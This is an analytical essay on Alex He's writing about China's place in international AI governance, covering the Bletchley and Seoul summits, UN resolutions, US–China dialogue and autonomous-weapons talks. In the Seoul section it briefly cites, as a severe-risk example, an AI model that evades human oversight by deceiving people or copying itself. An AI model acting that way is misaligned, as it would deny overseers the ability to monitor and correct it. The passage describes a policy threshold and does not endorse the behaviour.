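# Alex He on China's role in international AI governance and US–China AI dialogue

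## Who Alex He is and what he has written on China and AI

Xingqiang (Alex) He is a political scientist who studies China's digital governance, the laws, agencies and policies through which the Chinese state steers data, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2014 he has worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada, where he is now a senior fellow. Much of his recent writing touches on whether governments can agree on international rules for AI, and whether they can do so with China taking part. Governments took up this question in earnest in 2023.

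The question mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of these models, and the two governments distrust each other. Governments have sought common rules through summits, the United Nations, military diplomacy, and direct contact between Washington and Beijing.

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks include only non-officials, such as scholars and retired officers. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the two had held 14 rounds by 2026. Track 1 channels are harder to establish and maintain. In May 2026,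 the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to start one on AI.

### From the G20 to AI

Alex He began as a specialist on the United States. He earned a doctorate in international politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main academy for those fields, and became a senior fellow and associate professor at its Institute of American Studies. He was a visiting scholar at Johns Hopkins University in Washington in 2009–2010, and he co-wrote a history of China–US relations, published in Beijing in 2009. His 2016 book, *The Dragon's Footprints*, is about China's place in global economic governance under the G20, the forum of large economies.

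AI was a late addition to Alex He's research. *Alex He Bio*, which the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) posted in January 2022, lists his fields as global economic governance, the G20, Chinese domestic politics and Canada–China economic relations, none of them digital. CIGI's publications from 2023 onward list digital governance in China first.

Alex He is the sole author of two texts from these years. *State-Centric Data Governance in China* (He, 2023), a research paper, argued that Beijing's data regime pursues economic growth and national security together, at the expense of personal privacy, because the government keeps mostly unfettered access to personal data. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, argued that China will keep releasing open models as long as openness serves it.

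The rest is joint work. *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (Araya and He, 2024), a research paper written with CIGI senior fellow Daniel Araya, argues for negotiated limits on military uses of AI. Three reports summarise CIGI's yearly online workshops on China. Alex He wrote the first two with Robert Fay, then CIGI's managing director for the digital economy. *Digital Governance in China* (CIGI, 2023) covers data, AI and digital trade, and *Digital Governance* (CIGI, 2024) is largely about American technology controls. Alex He wrote the third with S. Yash Kalash, who directs CIGI's digital economy research, and Paul Samson, CIGI's president. Also titled *Digital Governance in China* (He, Kalash and Samson, 2025), it covers a workshop of 19 November 2024 on generative AI and digital assets.

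### Whose opinions the workshop report holds

That third report has more on AI policy than anything else published under Alex He's name, and it is easy to misuse. Its AI half summarizes a panel of about seventy minutes with five speakers. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies spoke on AI development and governance, Zeyi Yang of *WIRED* on the big technology firms, and Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University on the US–China race. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covered Chinese power and AI, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, covered the state of AI safety in China. Alex He is listed as a participant but not as a speaker, and the text does not identify who said what.

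Earlier reports in the series were more explicit about whose views they contained. In the report on the 2022 workshop, CIGI stated that the summary conveyed neither a consensus nor any individual's views. The report on the 2023 workshop states that it summarises the speakers' discussions. The 2025 report has only CIGI's standard notice, which attributes a publication's opinions to its authors. Read literally, the notice would make Alex He responsible for every sentence, including sentences that contradict each other.

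Some passages in the report can be traced to a particular speaker with fair confidence. The long passage on brain-inspired AI is probably from Hannas. It describes an approach that models the brain's processes, which China funds alongside large language models and brain-computer interfaces. *China’s Advanced AI Research*, published by Hannas's centre, CSET, covers the same three fields. The passage includes a survey of about 100 Chinese scientists, 84 percent of whom expected brain-inspired AI to overtake its competitors, and ends with a call for Western governments to watch this work more closely. Alex He's sole-authored 2026 commentary does not mention brain-inspired AI.

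The safe wording is therefore that He, Kalash and Samson *report* a view. "Alex He believes" fits the two texts he signed alone. The military AI paper is an intermediate case, because both authors endorse its argument but it doesn't show who drafted what.

### How far behind Chinese models are

China's participation matters technically because its companies build models close enough to the frontier to carry many of the same risks. In late 2024, Alex He and colleagues reported that the best Chinese models were approaching GPT-4. In December 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones.

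The 2024 comparison was less flattering than it sounds, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, some twenty months before the workshop. The comparison was also soon out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, before the report came out, so the report includes a footnote explaining the order of events.

Observers disagreed in 2026 about whether Chinese AI models were catching up with American ones. When DeepSeek released V4, McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, judged it uncompetitive with frontier American systems. He saw no evidence that the gap was shrinking, and credited US export controls on chips. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Alex He wrote that K3 narrowed the gap with two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, while noting that Moonshot itself conceded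 it was behind. Brookings' *Why Washington Fears China’s Open Source AI* added that with the gap that narrow, Chinese labs could hardly be relying on distillation alone (training their models on the outputs of stronger ones). These assessments concern different models released at different times, and K3, the later release, is better evidence of where the gap stood by July.

K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. In his commentary, Alex He treats this openness as more a strategy than a principle. It attracts developers and foreign users while China is catching up, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has argued that it does little commercial harm, because running a frontier model cheaply takes engineering and computing power that a download does not supply. Alex He expects that if Chinese firms catch up, they will have more incentive to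 protect their technology. He points to reports that Beijing is already restricting foreign access to the weights of its most advanced models. This matters to anyone drafting international rules because open weights spread beyond the reach of any agreement among a few companies, but closed Chinese models would give outsiders less to inspect.

### The rules China already has

China was early to regulate AI, and its government has issued binding rules since 2019 on subjects including deepfakes, generated content and personal data. According to He and colleagues, the state leads, but Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also have influence because they deal with regulators while rules are being made, and regulators sometimes adopt a company's own specifications.

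The provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next, took effect on 1 March 2022. According to CIGI's report on that year's workshop, their vague bans on harming national security or the public interest gave the state more control over what circulates online. The provisions also protected workers and gave Chinese internet users more rights over algorithms than users had anywhere else. It was unclear whether officials could enforce them. The same report likens Chinese regulators to start-ups that fail fast and early, then issue updates.

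China next regulated generative AI. According to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*, the interim measures in force since 15 August 2023 were the country's first administrative regulation on generative AI services. The police ministry and the broadcasting regulator were among the bodies that issued them, which suggests some of the concerns behind them. *Navigating China’s Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* highlights the provisions on "information content safety" and the tension between containing risk and encouraging innovation.

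Participants at the 2024 workshop expected a comprehensive national AI law to follow, with safety measures for foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a later survey, still describes separate measures for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative services, labelling of AI content, ethics, and chatbots that imitate people. None of these categories is specific to the most capable models.

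Any description of this system soon goes out of date. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) traced a cycle going back to 2017, in which Beijing moves between control and growth depending on how strong it thinks its technology and economy are.

### What "safety" means in Beijing

In one passage of the 2025 workshop report, He and colleagues write that Chinese AI governance focuses "more on regime stability than safe algorithms" and that its safety rules mainly protect the Communist Party and the state. Elsewhere they write that China has taken large-scale AI risk seriously since 2023. The Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body, stressed preventing AI risks in April 2023, and a Party plenum in 2024 proposed oversight systems for AI safety. Chinese researchers were studying the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry and how to make models unlearn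 dangerous material. Prominent experts wanted "red lines" that no AI system may cross, and wanted companies to put 10 to 20 percent of their resources into governance, safety and ethics.

The paper does not reconcile the two passages. If they come from different speakers, they need not agree, and the second does match the topic Ng spoke on. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security", so it can refer to both a rule against subversive text and a test of whether a model will help with bioweapons.

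Part of the conflict arises because the two passages are about different things. The first covers regulations, while the second mostly covers Party statements, research and proposals, few of which bind companies. Even the corporate practice in the second passage is ambiguous, because Zhipu AI and Alibaba use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The same method can teach a model to refuse requests for a pathogen recipe or questions about the Party's history.

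The history of China's concern with frontier risk suggests that it is not meant only for foreign audiences. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) dated its beginnings among leading Chinese scientists to about 2020. In 2021, Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and on technical countermeasures. The first AI safety summit, which created a diplomatic reason to express such concern, came two years later.

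The evidence since then is mixed. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China, but saw substantial domestic challenges ahead for the association. Its creation is good evidence that influential people in China care about these risks, but weaker evidence that the state does, because, according to the paper's title, the thinkers built it themselves.

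Public statements by China's top leaders have become blunter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, collects such statements. The July edition of its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The April edition quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at the 2025 World Economic Forum, comparing reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI picked these quotations to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so they establish what Chinese leaders will say in public, but not how often they say it or what they do afterwards.

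Others interpreted Xi's July address differently. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* called Beijing's norm-setting largely self-serving, a way to catch up in AI and export illiberal values. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, described a policy that ties advanced models to Party-state governance, from how developers align them to how China exports them.

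The workshop report's harsher passage is still fairly accurate about the binding rules. Most of them deal with content, services and users, and the promised safety law for foundation models has not arrived. By 2026, however, the passage looks too narrow as an account of what Chinese leaders and scientists worry about. The two motives are also less opposed than the report suggests. A party that wants to control everything has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls, and foreign negotiators can negotiate on the basis of that fear without sharing Beijing's views on censorship.

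## China's 2023 initiative, the AI safety summits and the United Nations

Alex He appears to have written nothing as sole author about China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the AI safety summits or the UN's resolutions on AI. Two texts he co-authored, the 2025 workshop report and the military AI paper, briefly discuss the summits and the UN. Neither mentions the initiative, a set of principles in which Beijing laid out what it wants from other governments.

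In the workshop report's one paragraph on the subject, He and colleagues write that China takes an active part in international AI governance but is shut out of some Western-led efforts, such as "the US AI Safety Summit". They say it is uncertain whether China will have a meaningful role in the new bodies for frontier AI safety. China is also building ties with developing countries, they write, through an AI policy dialogue with Africa and an AI centre for the BRICS group of emerging economies. They warn that these initiatives "risk deepening divisions". Kwan Yee Ng spoke on this topic at the workshop, so the paragraph may draw more on Ng than on Alex He.

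### What Beijing proposed in October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of the countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, noted that the announcement came two weeks before the British AI safety summit and that this timing helped China set the tone. Five days later, China's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly (Zhang 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

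The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is short and not binding. Much of it is about sovereignty. It calls on anyone supplying AI products abroad to respect the host country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". In practice, this would require a foreign chatbot in China to follow Chinese censorship rules and a Chinese chatbot in Europe to follow European privacy law.

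Beijing also wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase fits American export controls on chips, though the ministry names no country. The same passage calls for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. China had little to lose from this in 2023, when its companies were well behind, and it fits Alex He's view of Chinese openness as a strategy.

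China supports talks "within the United Nations framework" to set up an international body to govern AI. It wants developing countries to have more say and governments to decide by consensus. The UN suits China better than a summit because a summit's host chooses the guests, while every state has a seat in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. Consensus would also let any government, including China's, block a rule it disliked.

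On safety, the Initiative calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control at all times, and building systems that people can review, monitor and trace. But it contains no thresholds, inspections or deadlines, and no separate provisions for the most capable models, which were the main subject of the British summit.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Between November 2023 and November 2024, three meetings on frontier AI produced one new body and four joint texts, one of which China signed.

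| Date | Text or body | Parties | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| 2 November 2023 | Statement on testing frontier models | 10 countries and the EU, with leading developers | Not a party |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Not a party |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign |
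| 21 November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 9 countries and the European Commission | Not a member |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies to address them, while accepting that each country's approach might differ. NBC DFW (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that Beijing was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides". The declaration did not require any signatory to change its laws, but it put China on record,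 alongside the United States, as accepting that loss of control is a risk.

Araya and He wrongly say that Washington and Beijing signed the declaration "on the strategic risks posed by the applications of military AI". The declaration does not mention weapons or armed forces, so it isn't evidence that the two governments have agreed on anything about military AI.

On the summit's second and final day, a smaller group of governments met the leading developers and agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists neither China nor any Chinese company among the participants. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests" and to share test results where this was safe and secure. There was a practical reason to keep the group small, since a test for dangerous capabilities can show an attacker what a model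 can do, but it meant that practical work on frontier models began without China.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept this arrangement. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the organisers used the same invitation list as at Bletchley but invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The leaders had met the day before. They agreed to a declaration and an annex, a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, as shown in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

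The ministers' statement was more specific than anything from Bletchley. Governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that officials, academics and company representatives from China joined the discussions, but does not list China among the signatories. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists China as a participant but not among those that adopted the statement.

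Neither ministry gives a reason. Beijing may have objected to the thresholds, or to endorsing the results of a summit that had kept it out of the leaders' session. At least one Chinese company went further than its government and was among the sixteen AI firms that signed safety commitments in Seoul, promising to publish how they measure the risks of their frontier models. The Chinese government's "involvement" in the British and Korean summits, which He and colleagues mention, therefore consisted of signing the declaration at the first and attending the second.

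### The "US AI Safety Summit"

He and colleagues almost certainly mean the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US Commerce and State Departments hosted in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. No meeting officially had the name they use, but Reuters' *US to convene global AI safety summit in November* (2024) used much the same name for this one. The CIGI workshop took place the day before the meeting opened, which also fits.

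AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, expected the San Francisco gathering to be the "first get-down-to-work meeting" after Bletchley, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to its mission statement (2024). Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence".

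China's absence from the network goes back to the Seoul summit, where it was not invited to the leaders' session. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, observed that the network's attendees closely matched the signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy taking part only through the EU.

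The workshop report is right that China was excluded from the network. China had no official safety institute to send, and its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared only in 2025. But the network also admitted "government mandated offices", and China has many such offices, so it could have been admitted without an institute.

Excluding China from the San Francisco meeting is also hard to reconcile with the text it signed at Bletchley a year earlier, in which governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, the state newspaper China Daily ran an opinion piece, *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), which argued that nobody should exclude Beijing from setting global norms when it is pivotal to the technology's progress. The piece is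 not a government statement, but its complaint is close to the Initiative's objection to "exclusive groups".

### Two resolutions in the General Assembly

The United States and China supported each other's resolutions on AI at the UN. The 193-member General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution in March 2024 and the Chinese-led one on 1 July, both by consensus. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian AI.

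The American text promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), called it a good start. The Chinese text was about capacity building, or helping poorer countries get the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use AI. It affirmed that all nations should "enjoy equal opportunities" and called for help so that developing countries "will not be further left behind". The South China Morning Post reported that more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

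China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary, described the American one as "more general", and thanked the United States for its "positive role", according to Fortune (2024). The two countries did cooperate, but this required little of either, since neither resolution set limits on what a developer may build. The Chinese text's "equal opportunities" is also milder than the Initiative's equal rights and its attack on coercive measures, which probably made it easier for the United States to co-sponsor.

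China took a harder line in other UN negotiations. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that China worked with the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and promoted state-centric governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. These are the Initiative's principles, and they appeal to many governments that have no part in China's rivalry with the United States.

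### Africa, BRICS and the prediction of division

Alex He and colleagues do not explain how the African dialogue and the BRICS centre would deepen divisions. The obvious way would be for countries to split into two camps with different rules.

The signatures from 2023 and 2024 do not show such camps, and a government can send officials to China's meetings while helping Western institutes test models. Of the ten BRICS members the workshop report lists, five signed at Bletchley: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. India, Indonesia and the Emirates also signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both, and Kenya then became a founding member of the network that left China out.

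AI infrastructure may divide countries more than membership of international initiatives does. In a 2026 study, the Carnegie Endowment found that Huawei and other Chinese companies hold critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. This gives Beijing leverage over how those countries deploy AI and over the standards that govern it. Carnegie also acknowledges that Chinese offers are often cheaper and quicker to deploy than Western ones, so a country may buy them without agreeing with Beijing. Changing suppliers would still be expensive for that country.

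Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Countries that own neither chips nor models have little influence over AI standards, whichever they choose. The UN summit that Chatham House assessed led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues".

### Washington leaves, China stays

The workshop took place two weeks after Donald Trump's re-election, and the biggest change since then has been in the American position. China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control or global governance.

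CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* contrasts this with earlier American policy. During Trump's first term, the United States endorsed AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under Joe Biden, it backed Bletchley, the March 2024 resolution and a Council of Europe treaty. China's position changed little between Bletchley and 2025, and it still wanted international bodies that include everyone and decide by consensus.

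This also weakens Araya and He's recommendation, in the military AI paper, that the two countries work through the Global Partnership on AI and the UN. China did not belong to the partnership when the paper came out in December 2024, and within a year the US government had turned against UN governance of AI.

Meanwhile, China expanded its own programme, publishing a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Wu (2025) of Fudan University, in *From innovation to deployment*, saw the plan as a shift towards governing AI as infrastructure already in use across industry and society, with less weight on frontier research. On that reading, the plan offers much to developing countries but less to those who worry mainly about the next generation of models. MIRI stresses China's renewed call that month for "a widely recognized safety governance framework".

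At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The 2023 Initiative had proposed placing a future institution within the UN framework. Basing the organisation in China would give Beijing more influence over its staff, agenda and invitations, much like the influence the hosts had in San Francisco. If it attracted mainly governments that already buy Chinese technology, it would be the clearest case yet of what He and colleagues feared.

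The message had changed little when Xi addressed the conference on 17 July 2026. The Strategist quotes him calling for "a people-centered approach", a phrase from the first principle of the 2023 Initiative, and for a "just and equitable system" of global governance. Days later, in *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, described China as moving from principles to practice.

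The prediction of deeper division has therefore held up. The workshop report attributed the division mainly to China's outreach to developing countries, but the United States contributed at least as much by leaving forums in which both governments had participated.

### Self-interest and openings

The Strategist and MIRI draw opposite conclusions from the same Chinese statements. The Initiative's text readily supports The Strategist's charge that China's initiatives are largely self-serving, since a country under export controls has a clear interest in ending "unilateral coercive measures". Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, adds that China's framework prioritises sovereignty and state control and says little about actors outside government. She also warns that the Party's information controls are built into Chinese models and spread with them.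 The Initiative does contain clauses on privacy and discrimination, and it invites companies and civil organisations to take part, but it does not mention free expression.

None of this shows that China would refuse or break an agreement on frontier risk. Governments rarely sign agreements that do nothing for them.

MIRI can show that Beijing has publicly supported an international institution for AI since 2023, which gives foreign negotiators a stated position to hold it to. But MIRI's evidence is weaker than it looks. Its quotation from the Initiative joins a sentence about technology for preventing AI risks to one about a UN institution. In the text omitted between them, China demands equal rights for all countries and a greater voice and more assistance for developing ones. A reader of the shortened quotation would not learn that China's support for the institution came with those demands.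 MIRI also cites the Bletchley Declaration, but 28 countries and the EU agreed to that text, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's own priorities.

China's response to texts with specific terms would be better evidence than either set of quotations. The closest example is the Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds, which China discussed but did not sign. This is only modest evidence against MIRI's reading, because the organisers had kept China out of the leaders' session the day before.

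## Military AI and the case for rules agreed by Washington and Beijing

The Bletchley Declaration and the two UN resolutions of 2024 leave out military AI. Governments discuss it mainly in UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and at a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. In the military AI paper, Araya and He argue that such efforts depend on the United States and China, and that the two can reach agreements despite their rivalry.

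### The argument

Araya and He start from the premise that American influence is in relative decline and that regional powers such as Brazil, India, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye have gained influence. A growing number of states will build or buy AI weapons, which makes crises harder to predict.

AI is entering every part of military work. Araya and He compare it to electricity, which changed whole armed forces rather than just replacing one weapon with another. Their examples include drones, cyberattacks, supply, equipment repair and advice to commanders in battle. They concede that military AI may matter less than forecasters expect. But they warn that without oversight, the speed and scale of war could "simply spiral out of control".

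The two armed forces also watch and copy each other, and Araya and He call the result a typical security dilemma, in which each state's steps to protect itself look threatening to the other, leaving both less safe. The Pentagon is building a network to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is exploring how to find and strike that network's weak points. The Pentagon fears that the PLA will succeed, and the PLA fears falling further behind. Araya and He judge that the PLA cannot carry out this plan yet, but this largely fits their argument, because states in a security dilemma arm against what a rival might soon be able to do.

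In a strict security dilemma, both sides mainly want safety. Araya and He trace China's build-up to a deep sense of insecurity, sharpened by the technology the United States displayed in the 1991 Gulf War, but they also mention China's aggressive posture toward Taiwan. If Beijing wants AI weapons partly to take Taiwan, American fears have a real basis. Talks could still prevent accidents, but they would do little to slow the arms race.

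Washington and Moscow negotiated over missile defence, intermediate-range missiles, space weapons and biological weapons while they were enemies. Araya and He draw on this history to conclude that AI needs a new generation of arms control. They suggest thinking about military AI in terms of "mutually assured destruction", the nuclear stalemate in which neither side could attack and survive.

### The evidence on China's armed forces

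China's military, the PLA, aims to complete its modernisation by 2035 and to be "world-class" by the middle of the century. According to Araya and He, it is furthest along in drones. China has become the world's leading exporter of combat drones, and in 2018 a Chinese company showed it could coordinate 56 uncrewed boats. In a 2023 exercise, dozens of drones seemed to recover from jamming and then find and destroy targets without an operator. The account of that exercise comes from a series made by the PLA's political department, so it is better evidence of what the PLA wants to be seen doing than of how its drones would perform in a war.

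AI-assisted command was much less advanced. Araya and He found that it was at an early stage because the PLA lacked real-war data and large models to train. Two Chinese systems that did well in wargaming competitions, "Prophet" and "War Skull", had learned only from simulated battles. Chinese military scholars also insisted that humans keep control of strategic decisions, and most PLA research focused on running operations, the level below strategy.

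Most of the sources behind this account date from 2020 to 2023, and one of the two obstacles has since shrunk as Chinese large models have improved. The shortage of war data is harder to fix, and the United States has been gathering such data. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian, reports more than 1,000 American strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, in a campaign that used AI-enabled targeting. China's lag in command may therefore have grown, which by the paper's logic gives the PLA more reason to hurry.

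Much of the technology comes from civilian companies. Araya and He cite a CSET study in which private firms made up 61 percent of 273 suppliers to the PLA. That is a share of firms, not of spending, so private companies may not supply most of what the PLA buys, but an agreement on military AI would still have to deal with many businesses that also sell to civilians. Araya and He add that the PLA still obtains advanced AI chips, despite American export controls, by buying through Chinese universities and private companies.

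### What Araya and He recommend

The paper closes with a table of five kinds of engagement between the two countries.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on responsible AI principles | Talks on practices, guidelines and accountability, leading to shared ethical principles, especially for military AI |
| Capacity building and education | Workshops, training and academic exchanges on military AI law and policy for policy makers and legal experts |
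| Research collaboration | Joint research on common problems such as AI transparency, to support shared guidelines and best practices |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Agreed strategies for assessing and reducing risk, and mechanisms for sharing information on risks and incidents |
| Track diplomacy | Use of diplomatic channels to work toward shared standards for developing military AI and lower the risk of an arms race |

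In their conclusion, Araya and He call for forums in which policy makers, industry, researchers and civil society can share concerns, and they describe global governance of military AI as a task for a generation. Their recommendations are much more modest than their argument. They appeal to treaties that limited weapons, but none of their five proposals would limit any weapons. Perhaps they are being realistic, since at one point they write that diplomatic cooperation between the most powerful states "has largely become impossible", though later they say that both governments understand how important it is.

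The fourth proposal is the most concrete. It amounts to a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. But Washington would probably hesitate, because by the paper's own account the PLA is looking for weak points in American systems, and an honest report of a failure would reveal one. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) suggests that the State Department share information on how to make sure AI-enabled weapons perform as designed. This version is easier to accept because countries can exchange testing methods without disclosing what went wrong in a particular system.

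### China's position on autonomous weapons

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to the Geneva talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called it the country's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021). Araya and He report that China asked states to be prudent, to keep AI weapons "under human control" and not to seek absolute military advantage. The last request mainly concerned the United States, the only country close to such an advantage in 2021.

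Araya and He call China's position on autonomous weapons ambiguous. Most other major military powers oppose a pre-emptive ban, but China supports one if states first agree on how to define such weapons. They write that China has held this view since it first took part in the talks, but its statements have been less consistent. According to Lawfare, China's December 2016 paper supported a legally binding protocol, and its April 2018 paper omitted that support. Days later, Chinese diplomats called for a ban, but only on using the weapons, which would leave states free to develop them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

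China spelled out what it would ban four years later. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), an "unacceptable" weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

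The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, since nobody could call it back and it might attack their own troops. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A drone that picks its own human targets would fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch, or if it could tell a soldier from a civilian most of the time.

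The working paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. China wants each country to choose its own safeguards for these weapons. Many realistic weapons are neither "acceptable" nor covered by China's proposed ban. If jamming cuts the link to an attack drone that chooses its own targets, nobody can suspend it, so it is not "acceptable". But if the drone aims at tanks and does not learn, the ban would not cover it either.

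Gerald Mako reaches a similar verdict in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026). He calls the line "remarkably narrow", notes that China kept it unchanged through the 2025 talks, and argues that it leaves out many of the systems China is developing. In China's defence, its diplomats invited more specific criteria for two of the five characteristics and cited the existing protocol on blinding lasers as a model for a binding ban. A narrow treaty could be widened later, but the PLA would give up almost nothing under the ban as written.

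### Whether anyone could check

An outsider can see only the first of China's five characteristics by looking at the weapon. The others depend largely on software. A software update could change a drone that waits for an operator's approval before every shot into one that fires without it, even the day after an inspection. To prove which version it uses in combat, a state would have to show its code to a rival, which neither Washington nor Beijing wants to do.

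Countries assess their own weapons instead. China is party to a treaty that requires it to review whether new weapons are lawful, but Mako says it reveals very little about those reviews and that other major powers are similarly secretive. He thinks this makes it nearly impossible to check compliance with existing or new rules.

That is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what AI weapons can do, but a weaker one to rules on conduct. If two governments agree to warn each other before testing drone swarms near a disputed coast, or to answer a hotline after a collision, each will soon find out whether the other has kept its word.

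### The Cold War comparison

The Cold War treaties that worked best dealt with things that inspectors could count. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Governments owned those missiles, which had no civilian use. Private companies, by contrast, develop much of AI for ordinary customers, and some Chinese firms release their models' weights. A ceiling on the technology would also harm the civilian economy, which both governments want to grow.

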